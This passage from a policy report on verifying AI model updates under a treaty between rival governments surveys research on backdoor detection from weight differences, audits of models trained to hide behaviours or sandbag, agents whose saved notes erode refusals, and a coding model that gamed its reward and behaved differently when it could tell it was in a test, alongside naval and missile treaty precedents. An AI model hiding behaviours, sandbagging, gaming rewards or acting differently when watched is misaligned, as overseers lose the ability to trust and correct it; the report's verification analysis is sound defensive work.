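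*Diff Mining* was also tested on a model that another team had trained to hide what it had learned. This version of Llama 3.3 70B held 52 false beliefs about the tastes of the AI graders used in training, for example that they prefer recipes with chocolate. One pass brought up words connected to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". A reviewer who saw "chocolate" on the list would still have to work out what the model believed about it. The method also brought up nothing related to many of the other beliefs.

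The strongest comparison so far is in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026). The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One made the model talk about whales whenever a code phrase appeared, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever a user mentioned him. They then ran several comparison methods on the same models.

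The researchers' best method finds the main directions in which the weight delta pushes the model, then uses the base model to translate them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor ranked in the top ten of about 72,500. Half of the settings used versions of the backdoor that the researchers had trained to be harder to detect.

Most research of this kind doesn't measure false alarms, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did. For each backdoored model, they trained a clean twin on the same prompts with ordinary answers. In most of the twins, the words that would indicate a backdoor did not rank high. But when the researchers used an adapter to plant a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the clean twin looked just as suspicious, because both models had been trained on refusals. In that case, the method showed what the training was about but not whether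 it had done any harm.

An honest update could raise the same alarm. If OpenAI retrained a model to refuse more jailbreaks, reviewers would find words about refusal throughout the weight delta, as they would if OpenAI had planted a way around the refusals.

The score of 11 out of 12 also somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a real review. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas a real reviewer would have to spot "whale" in a list that might also contain "the" and "for". The bad examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, and the share could be far smaller in a realistic attack. When the researchers tried several ways of hiding a backdoor, no single method worked against all of them, so the researchers recommend using more than one kind.

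### What the numbers in the change give away

Some detectors examine the change without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 statistics and train a simple classifier on examples of clean and poisoned adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on adapters it hadn't seen, for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using little more than the size of the numbers in the adapters.

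Both results, including the perfect scores, come from models hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. The first detector also needs labelled examples. A rival government wouldn't supply examples of its own backdoors, and a classifier trained on one kind of backdoor may not recognise another.

*SilentCall* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Models with a backdoor had moved further from the base model than clean models trained with the same recipe, although both scored alike on standard tests. Every fine-tuning run moves the weights somewhat, so reviewers need a clean model for comparison. The researchers made theirs by leaving out the poisoned half of the data, which reviewers couldn't do without knowing which half was poisoned. The review body could instead write its own examples for the same purpose and train a comparison model on them.

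Reviewers could also use the weight delta to monitor the model after they approve it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that flags requests that activate the changed directions unusually strongly. The paper reports that in its tests the method stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of the others. But 1% of a billion requests a day would be 10 million false alarms, so the operator would need a much lower rate or a second check that takes little compute.

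Asking the changed model to explain the change would be more convenient. *Did you lie?* found that ordinary questions don't work, but training may help. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes it describe what the fine-tuning did. The method worked in one setting with hidden behaviours and another with new knowledge, but an adapter trained for one setting was essentially useless in the other. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) found that even a tiny addition to one layer of Qwen3-14B made the model report its learned behaviours 2.38 times as often. However, an owner who expects such questions can train its model not to answer them.

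### Audits of models with planted aims

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to conceal one of 14 behaviours in this way. One of these behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, is particularly relevant to an agreement between rivals. An AI agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right.

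The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models. Tools that look inside the model helped on some of the easier models, but the agent did slightly better without them on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

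Allowing the agent ten guesses is generous, because a reviewer who made one correct accusation and nine false ones would seriously damage relations between two governments. All 56 models had something hidden in them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean one. On the other hand, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. The agent also had no earlier version of each model to compare it with.

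One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. It succeeded almost every time once it could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept generating users who worked at Anthropic. Reviewers could use the same method to check whether a model behaves differently towards, say, Chinese officials.

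Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Another 2025 experiment tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. This is worrying for an update channel because an update that taught the model to sandbag would let the owner hide new abilities from every later inspection.

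*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that training a few parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour worked on all seven AuditBench models its researchers tried. They had first screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed their hidden behaviour, so the result is little evidence about the other six. Those six may well be closer to what a careful government would build.

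The table lists the main results. They come from different models and use different measures of success, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What reviewers need | What it found | False alarms | Was the change hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Internals of both versions | Broad subject in 91% of 33 models | Unknown, as every model had a subject to find | No |
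| Output differences (Kocher and colleagues) | Output scores of both versions | Words linked to at least a third of 52 beliefs | Unknown, as the test used no clean model | Yes |
| Weight delta read as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Clean twins of one backdoor also ranked high | Yes, behind triggers and, in half the settings, by further training |
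| Adapter statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | The adapter and labelled examples | All poisoned adapters in the test | None in the test | Behind triggers |
| Audit by an AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Freedom to prompt the model | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Unknown, as all 56 models had a hidden behaviour | Yes |

Most updates are presumably honest, so even a good detector's alarms would often be false. Suppose one update in 100 is bad, and the detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be justified. An alarm should therefore lead to questions and further tests, and the owner should be free to submit a revised dataset without admitting guilt.

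Better tools won't remove all the uncertainty, because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, theory allows some hidden behaviours that no efficient test can find.

### What the delta, the adapter and the dataset each reveal

The dataset is the best place to catch openly harmful content. A reader would immediately notice reckless investment advice among the tax examples, even if it were only a tiny part of a large update that left no clear trace in the model's activations. But the same reader would see nothing wrong with a list of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats.

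With a weight delta, reviewers can test the March model itself and can find traits that aren't apparent from the dataset. One of the 33 models in Minder and colleagues' experiment had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone, and their agent detected this from the activation differences without asking the model any questions.

An adapter allows the same tests, and its small size makes some other checks easier. The detectors with perfect scores all worked on adapters. A full delta can spread a change over many more directions, although Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method also found the backdoors planted by full fine-tuning. Reviewers shouldn't treat the adapter format as a safety measure in itself, since a rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

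If reviewers have the dataset, the change and the January weights, an owner who wants to hide something has to get it past both the people reading the data and the tests of the resulting model. Replaying the training confirms that the dataset produced the change. If a batch of 200 examples looks odd, the reviewers can also leave it out, retrain and see how the model changes. At a few minutes per run, they could do this dozens of times in a day. The main drawback for an owner that follows the rules is that the reviewers see everything it did.

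The parties could also make detection easier by having the joint review body insist on one purpose per update, because traces are clearest when an update concerns one narrow subject. An owner that wanted better tax advice, a new language and a safety repair would have to file three requests. This would be slow, and reviewers would still have to test the three changes together before approving the final weights.

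### If the inspectors misjudged the January model

Without a trusted earlier version, the task is much harder. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen* for studying this case. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and nothing to compare the model with. Reviewers of an update, by contrast, can ignore whatever the January and March versions have in common, which is nearly all of their content.

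Reviewers may be able to use the earlier version of a model to choose test questions before the owner trains the new one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned it would be on particular questions afterwards.

But a comparison can't find a fault that both versions share. Suppose the January model already favoured its owner's country in policy discussions and the inspectors missed it. The March model would do the same, but neither the weight delta nor any other comparison would reveal it. The January inspectors could easily have missed the fault if they were no better than the AuditBench agent, which failed in 42% of its attempts even with its best tool.

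A small update could also bring out something already in the base model. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes the effect this way, and this would explain how changing fewer than 20,000 numbers can alter a model's behaviour on so many subjects. In that case, reviewers could understand the delta perfectly and still be surprised by the result, because most of what produces the behaviour lies in weights they accepted in January. A freeze would leave the same fault in place, but no later training could bring it out.

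Reviewers should therefore examine the whole March model from time to time as if they had never seen it before, not only its differences from January. If somebody invents a better test in June, reviewers should also run it on the sealed copy of the January weights, because every later approval depends on that first inspection.

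## How do systems that keep learning fit either design?

Both designs assume that a model changes only when its owner stops to train it. Most models still work that way, because new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as a main obstacle to continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

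A system can learn during use by changing its main weights, by changing a small module beside fixed weights, or by adding to notes, documents and tools outside the network. A freeze stops changes to the main weights but not to the notes, documents and tools. Whether it allows changes to the small module depends on how the parties define the inspected model.

### Models that update their own weights

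Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. It learns a short text like this:

1. The model reads the text and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on those statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the text without seeing it.
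4. During an earlier practice phase, the researchers use the scores as rewards, so that the model learns to write more useful statements.

A 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 47.0% after learning from its own statements. Fine-tuning on the text alone raised the score to only 33.5%. But when the researchers trained the model on one text after another, its answers about earlier texts gradually got worse.

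Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, updates its commercial Composer model from live use. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a trial with real users, the share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

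A model can change its own weights without training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights, its graded answers to maths problems and 20 test runs. The model wrote code to change some of the weights, compared its answers before and after, and decided whether to keep the edit. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

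Inspectors who watch chips for signs of training could miss this kind of edit. Fan and colleagues' method only runs the model, as ordinary use does, so power sensors would presumably not record the dip in power that a training update causes. Hashes and replay would still reveal the edit.

A freeze forbids all of this, but its wording has to cover temporary changes too. In test-time training, a program adapts the weights to a single problem. Zweiger and colleagues tried it on eight visual puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them with the right settings. After the model was trained to choose its own settings, it succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with none when its weights stayed fixed. If an operator adapted the January model to each problem and then discarded the change, the stored file would always have the right hash, even though different weights had produced the answers.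 A freeze should therefore apply to the weights in use as well as to the file on disk.

### Small modules that learn beside fixed weights

*Titans* (2025) describes a network with a small memory module that learns as the model reads. An attention mechanism handles the most recent text, and a set of fixed parameters holds knowledge about the task. The memory module has its own weights, which change more when the text is surprising. If a long contract contains one unusual clause, that clause should change these weights more than the standard paragraphs around it do. The model can then draw on the module when the clause is no longer within reach of the attention mechanism.

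Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend this to a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. A block with period C keeps its weights θ fixed for C tokens. It then adds up the corrections from all of them:

θ(new) = θ(old) − Σ η · ∂L/∂θ

One block might change every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. The faster block adapts quickly but soon loses what it learned, while the slower one retains what it learns for longer. At the extreme, the main layers of an ordinary language model never change during use.

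These are still research systems. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent rebuild, notes that the original publication came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard to reproduce. Behrouz and colleagues tested their ideas in a prototype called Hope. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Hope outperformed a standard model on several benchmarks, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, said the results don't solve the problem of forgetting.

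Behrouz and colleagues argue that a system that keeps learning has no clear border between training and use. A treaty that forbade "training" would therefore be hard to apply to it. The parties would do better to list which numbers may change, by what rule, and when they return to their starting values.

If the module starts afresh with each conversation, a freeze could reasonably allow it. The parties would register the fixed weights, the module's starting values and the update rule, and an inspector could replay the conversation from the beginning. Behrouz and colleagues describe one variant that resets its faster blocks this way. Inspectors would still have to test the model after the module has read a lot of text, because the module's behaviour may change as it reads.

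A module that keeps what it learned from one user when it serves the next is much harder to check. Once the module has processed a billion tokens, an inspector replaying one response might have to start from the first token. If the operator saved a copy of the module every million tokens, the inspector would have to replay at most a million. For a module with a billion weights at two bytes each, those thousand copies would take 2 TB, which is manageable. But replaying the module's updates means replaying training, which is harder to repeat exactly than ordinary use. The power sensors would also detect training all the time. A freeze should probably forbid modules that carry anything over between users.

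### Notes and tools outside the weights

Deployed products often learn by writing things down. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, can save a short note after each task. When it gets a new task x, a program finds the relevant notes M(x) and places them in the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the resulting output as:

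y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ. The weights stay the same, but the answer to the same task can change whenever the notes change.

ChatGPT does something similar with conversations. NDTV's *ChatGPT Is 'Dreaming' To Cure Its Digital Amnesia* describes how, after a user closes a chat, the system reviews the transcript during a quiet period and updates a profile of the user. If the user mentions a trip in April, the profile should treat it as past by June. In OpenAI's own tests, the first version of this memory recalled facts correctly 41.5% of the time. Arora's *ChatGPT can now remember better* (2026) reports that the June 2026 upgrade raised the recall score from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the score for following users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

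Anthropic also uses the name "dreaming" for a process that revises an agent's notes between sessions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory while leaving the old one intact. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes this as a way to organise memories and correct mistakes.

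The company's tests show why corrections matter. In one, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red and noted down the wrong location for a building. It kept falling into the same trap until dreaming compared the note with the original record and fixed it. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's article, also compares how different models kept notes on the game. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge, while the newer Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the notes.

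A comparison on company documents comes closer to isolating the effect. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that Opus 5 met 61% of the criteria on 25 questions when it could use an organised set of linked notes as well as search, and 53% with search alone. The notes made no clear difference on a task where finding one document was usually enough.

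If models get good enough at using long prompts, their owners may no longer need to change the weights after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes this argument to optimists about current training methods. An employee may need six months to become useful, and a model with a large enough context window could read six months of work. A freeze would then hold the owner back less than benchmark trends suggest, but it would also give the rival much less assurance.

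### A frozen agent that stops refusing

Suppose inspectors in January accept a coding agent with an empty memory file. The operator freezes the weights and deploys it. After each job, the agent records which strategy succeeded, and by March the file contains 300 notes.

An inspector picks a response from March. The operator brings the weights, the response and the full prompt, including the notes the agent had retrieved, to the sealed room. The weights match the January hash and the replay reproduces every word, so the check passes. Even so, the agent may now write malicious code that it would have refused to write in January.

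Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a change like this in an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent initially refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. It then spent three rounds on a standard set of programming tasks and summarised the strategies that had worked. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

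Zhao and colleagues found a change in the same direction in all seven models they tested, though it was usually smaller. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful requests to a web-browsing agent, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without notes and 51% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, so the content of the notes caused the change, not the longer prompt.

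Zhao and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that most of the notes were about how to get something done, and almost nothing in them covered when to refuse. The more notes the agent retrieved at once, the more often it behaved unsafely. Including notes about refusals reduced the unsafe behavior, but the agent then refused some harmless requests.

Notes can also distort behaviour unrelated to refusing. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings, so it began offering refunds nobody had asked for. They also wrote 40 test cases in which the action with the best record would harm the user or the business. Several leading models chose that action in more than 60% of them. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this choice, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

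All of these changes were accidental, but an operator could change its model's conduct deliberately by writing the notes itself or adding a standing instruction to favour the model owner's country. Neither would breach a rule that covers only the weights.

### What else an agreement would have to record

The freeze would have to cover the whole system, or at least require the operator to log the parts that may change. The sizes below are rough estimates that assume 500 words per note, four bytes per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

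| Part | What the operator logs | Size of the log | What inspection takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Each version of the memory, and the notes used for each response | A few megabytes for 413 files | 18 minutes to read nine notes, 14 hours for 413 |
| Documents | The collection's hash, and the passages used | 1.7 GB for a collection of 420 million tokens | About 21,000 hours to read it all, so only samples |
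| Instructions | The full text and every change | A few kilobytes | Minutes to read, plus a new round of tests |
| Tools | Program code, permissions and every result returned | From kilobytes to many gigabytes | A software audit, and stored copies of web pages for replay |
| Reasoning budget | Tokens and attempts allowed and used | A few bytes per response | Tests at the highest permitted setting |

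The document row uses the size of the collection in Anthropic's tests, which 杨 gives as 350,000 documents.

Inspecting the tools may take the most skill. Shao and colleagues found that agents that wrote their own tools created and reused tools with potential security holes in more than 76% of cases. The agents also failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. An agreement could limit an agent to a list of approved tools, but then the agent couldn't write a new one during a job.

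The reasoning budget is easy to log but can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's agent platform, a separate grader can send work back for revision, three times by default and up to 20 times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 30%, the attempts are independent and the grader always recognises success. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.7ⁿ

This gives 66% for three attempts and 99.9% for 20. Real attempts are less independent than this and real graders make mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, inspectors who tested the system with three attempts could badly underestimate what it can do with 20.

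An operator may refuse to let a rival read its agents' notes, which could contain customers' secrets or classified material. Inspectors could instead test the notes without reading them, by putting the same harmful requests to the frozen model in the sealed room with and without the notes and seeing only the rates. A drop like the one from 99.4% to 54.4% would be obvious after a few dozen requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 22%, they would need about 1,000 requests with the notes and as many without. Memories kept for individual users are harder to test, because a million users have a million different memories and inspectors could test only a sample.

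### When the weights change every few hours

An update channel can allow some continual learning, but reviewers can't keep up if they study each change separately. A new version every five hours adds up to about 1,750 a year. If a review took 30 days, the initial period in MIRI's draft treaty, another 144 versions would be waiting when it finished.

The reviewers couldn't read the data either. Cursor uses billions of tokens for each cycle, and reading one billion would take about 50,000 hours, so ten thousand people would have to read without a break to finish before the next version. Automatic detectors that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless changes would produce about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days.

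Computers could still replay the training from recorded sessions to confirm where each version came from, but nobody would have judged whether that version was acceptable.

Small changes can also add up. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps as the models trained on coding tasks they had set for themselves. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might have approved every step, so reviewers should compare each new version with the January model.

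Learning separately for each user would make review even harder. The model could behave differently for different users, and the joint review body would have to approve thousands of models instead of one. Goodhart told IBM that trust in AI today depends on static weights, because what worked yesterday should work today.

### Approving the way a model learns

The joint review body could approve the learning procedure and its data sources, and let the owner install the resulting updates without further review. The approval would cover the training code, the reward rules, the automatic tests and the conditions under which learning must stop. Medical device regulators already approve some changes in advance in a similar way.

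An automatic test before each release seems to help. In the sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' best edit, a program tested each edit once on problems the model couldn't see before the model could submit it. The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight sessions, and the version in use never became less accurate. In an earlier set-up without this test, a 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. However, the two set-ups used different models, and the test measured only accuracy in mathematics.

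An approved procedure can still teach the wrong thing. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so those sessions never received a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward rule. Under this design, the rivals would have to approve that change, because it altered the procedure.

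The safety tests might also miss problems that appear only in real use. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one.

Training on data that looks harmless doesn't guarantee a safe model either. The models in Shao and colleagues' experiment became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even though no outsider supplied harmful examples. An owner could also abuse an approved data source. If the model learns from users, the owner could pay a few hundred people to act as users and reward whatever behaviour it wants the model to learn.

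The approval also has to limit how much the model decides for itself. SEAL lets a model write its own training data and, for the puzzles, choose its training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself, including its weights and the software around it. Reviewers who approved a procedure that broad would be approving almost any change.

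Approving a procedure therefore seems acceptable only with firm stopping rules. For example, learning could stop automatically if the refusal rate moved more than two percentage points from its January value. The inspectors would choose the test questions and keep them secret, because otherwise the owner could train the model to pass them.

### Limiting where and how much the weights may change

A rule could confine all learning to one adapter or a few blocks. The inspector could then confirm by hash that the rest of the model still matched the January version. The small modules in Behrouz and colleagues' work would suit such a rule, since only a few blocks change at a time.

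A limit on the size of changes should apply to the total distance from the January weights. If each update could move them by 0.01% of their overall size, 1,750 updates in the same direction would move them by 17.5%.

Neither limit is a good guide to how the model will behave. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of their 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of a single matrix with large random numbers, and the copy solved almost nothing. Earlier experiments with tiny adapters show that far gentler changes can also have broad effects. Fan and colleagues' rules barred the models from editing the first and last layers, yet the smaller models still broke themselves. These limits make checking easier, but they shouldn't replace testing.

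### Collecting changes for a monthly review

The operator could keep an approved model in service and let a copy learn in the background. Once a month, the joint review body would examine the copy and decide whether it may replace the approved version. The body would conduct 12 reviews a year instead of about 1,750, and every response would come from an inspected model.

Learning in batches can work well. SEAL answered 43.8% of the questions correctly when it learned 200 texts in a single training run, compared with 47.0% when it learned one text at a time. Anthropic's memory system already allows something similar for notes, and developers can apply the revisions automatically or review them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*.

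But a month's delay makes learning from live users less effective. Jackson and colleagues want the model that generates the data to be the same as the one they are training, or nearly so, which is a major reason for Cursor's five-hour cycle. If users spent a month with the approved version while the copy kept learning, they would be reacting to a model that resembled the copy less and less. Jackson and colleagues expect this to make training harder and more likely to exaggerate some behaviours.

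A month of mixed changes is also harder to interpret than one narrow update, because training on many subjects leaves fainter traces. Reviewers could ask for the intermediate versions and search for the week when a behaviour appeared. Monthly review still seems to fit an update channel best, since people judge a model before it goes into service. But a company like Cursor would lose much of the benefit of learning quickly, and an urgent repair would need a faster procedure.

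### Returning to the inspected version

The agreement could let a system learn for a limited time and then require the operator to restore the inspected version. This is particularly easy for notes, because clearing them restores exactly the system the inspectors tested. The operator can also restore the weights if it keeps the January file. Under a freeze, the parties could allow memory during a job and require the operator to clear it afterwards.

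A reset limits how long unwanted changes can build up, but those changes may appear quickly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, unsafe behaviour rose sharply early on and then stayed high. None of the models recovered by itself, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. If most of the change happened within the first 20 tasks and an agent handled 100 a day, a nightly reset would still leave the agent in its altered state for about four-fifths of the day.

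Resets also erase useful experience. An agent that spent a week learning how a hospital's records work would have to start again after the reset. The parties could reduce this loss by approving some notes, such as a description of the database, and restoring them along with the weights.

An operator could get around a reset by keeping the raw records. Anthropic's dreaming process can build a new memory from up to 100 past sessions, so a single run could restore much of what an agent had lost. An owner that had saved its users' sessions could also retrain the January weights in a single run. The reset would therefore have to cover session logs that the agent can read, and the operator would keep sealed copies for inspectors who want to replay old responses.

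## How have earlier agreements and regulators handled changes to approved equipment?

For a century, rivals have negotiated rules on how much each may alter the weapons it is allowed to keep. Regulators have written similar rules for software in medical devices and voting machines. Nobody designed these rules for neural networks, so any lesson drawn from them about a freeze or an update channel is an inference.

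### Battleships with a 3,000-ton allowance

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came close to a freeze. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy listed by name the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each could keep. With a few listed exceptions, none of the five powers could start building a new one for ten years.

The navies expected aircraft and submarines to become more dangerous in that time, so the treaty allowed a party to rebuild a ship, but only for "providing means of defense against air and submarine attack" (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The party could thicken the deck against bombs or add bulges, hollow structures along the hull that absorb a torpedo's explosion. The additions could weigh at most 3,000 tons per ship, which was 14% of the displacement of the old American battleship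 Florida and 7% of that of Britain's Hood.

The treaty banned changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. France and Italy negotiated an exception that let them fit thicker armour and bigger guns, and Britain got one for work it had already begun on the Renown.

This rule allowed changes only for a certain purpose and up to a certain size. A freeze on an AI model could include a similar exception for updates that close a security hole, though it is much harder to tell what a change to the weights is for than to see that a steel bulge is defensive.

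The rule had gaps. The treaty never defined "reconstructed", provided for no inspectors, and required the parties to report the dimensions of replacement ships but not the rebuilding of old ones. In the 1920s Britain objected when the US Navy wanted to raise the maximum elevation of its battleships' guns to increase their range. The treaty mentioned the guns' calibre, number and mounting but not their elevation, and the US government held that it was free to make the change. A rule that covers only a model's weights has the same kind of gap, because the operator can get better results from the same weights with a larger reasoning budget.

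### A defensive allowance that made carriers bigger

The 3,000-ton allowance also gave the parties a way around another limit. The treaty capped aircraft carriers at 27,000 tons, but each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and could use the hulls of warships it would otherwise have had to scrap. A U.S. Navy history suggests that this clause, perhaps unintentionally, encouraged the parties to convert those hulls.

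The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. Each displaced about 36,000 tons, 9% over the limit. The navy justified the excess by citing the allowance for defences against air and submarine attack, although that allowance was for existing ships and these two were still under construction. This reading was strained but not absurd, because the clause does mention aircraft carriers.

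Each permission was reasonable separately, but combining them caused the problem. An update channel could have the same problem if it exempted both security repairs and conversions to a shorter number format. An owner could make a borderline change under each exemption and end up with a model that no reviewer had seen. The parties should say whether exemptions can be combined, and probably require a test of the combined result.

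### When does a missile become a new missile?

SALT II, which the American and Soviet leaders signed in 1979, limited the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side and tried to slow their improvement. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) barred each side from testing or deploying "new types of ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles), except for one new light missile each.

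A missile counted as new if it differed in any of these ways from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979:

- It had a different number of stages, or a stage used solid instead of liquid propellant or the reverse.
- Its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers, including the warheads' re-entry vehicles, the device that aims them and any decoys.

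Under this rule, a 20-metre missile could grow by a metre and still count as the old type. Every version was measured against the missiles of 1979, so small changes couldn't add up to more than 5%. If each version had only had to stay within 5% of the previous one, five changes could have made the missile 28% longer. A limit on changes to a model's weights needs a fixed reference point for the same reason.

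SALT II allowed the one new missile a period of development, followed by something like a freeze. The number of stages and the propellant were fixed from the first launch, but the other measurements could vary for up to 25 launches, or until deployment if that came sooner. Over the last 12 of those launches, no two values of the same measurement could differ by more than 10%. After that, each measurement had to stay within 5% of its final value. Each party had to tell the other when the first launch took place and when the development period ended.

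The 5% rule led to a dispute within a few years. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new missile, then tested another, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration said that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by much more than 5%. Moscow replied that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight. The two sides had no agreed measurement of the SS-13, which long predated the treaty, so they disagreed about the baseline as well as the change.

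The United States also argued that the SS-25 broke a rule about spare capacity, even if it was only a modernised SS-13. If an existing type of missile carried one re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Otherwise, the owner could later add more warheads without changing the missile much.

The joint commission that handled such complaints didn't settle the matter. The US Senate had never ratified SALT II, and in 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer follow its limits.

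The parties to an AI agreement could avoid the argument about the baseline by keeping a sealed copy of the January weights with an agreed hash. They could still disagree about whether the change matters.

### Permission to modernise

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, was more permissive about improvements. Article VII, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, states that "modernization and replacement of ABM systems or their components may be carried out", subject to the rest of the treaty. A 1972 agreement on offensive missiles has a similar article, according to the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, and separately bans converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction,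 and Notification Thereof* sets out how the parties were to dismantle missile-defence equipment when they replaced it.

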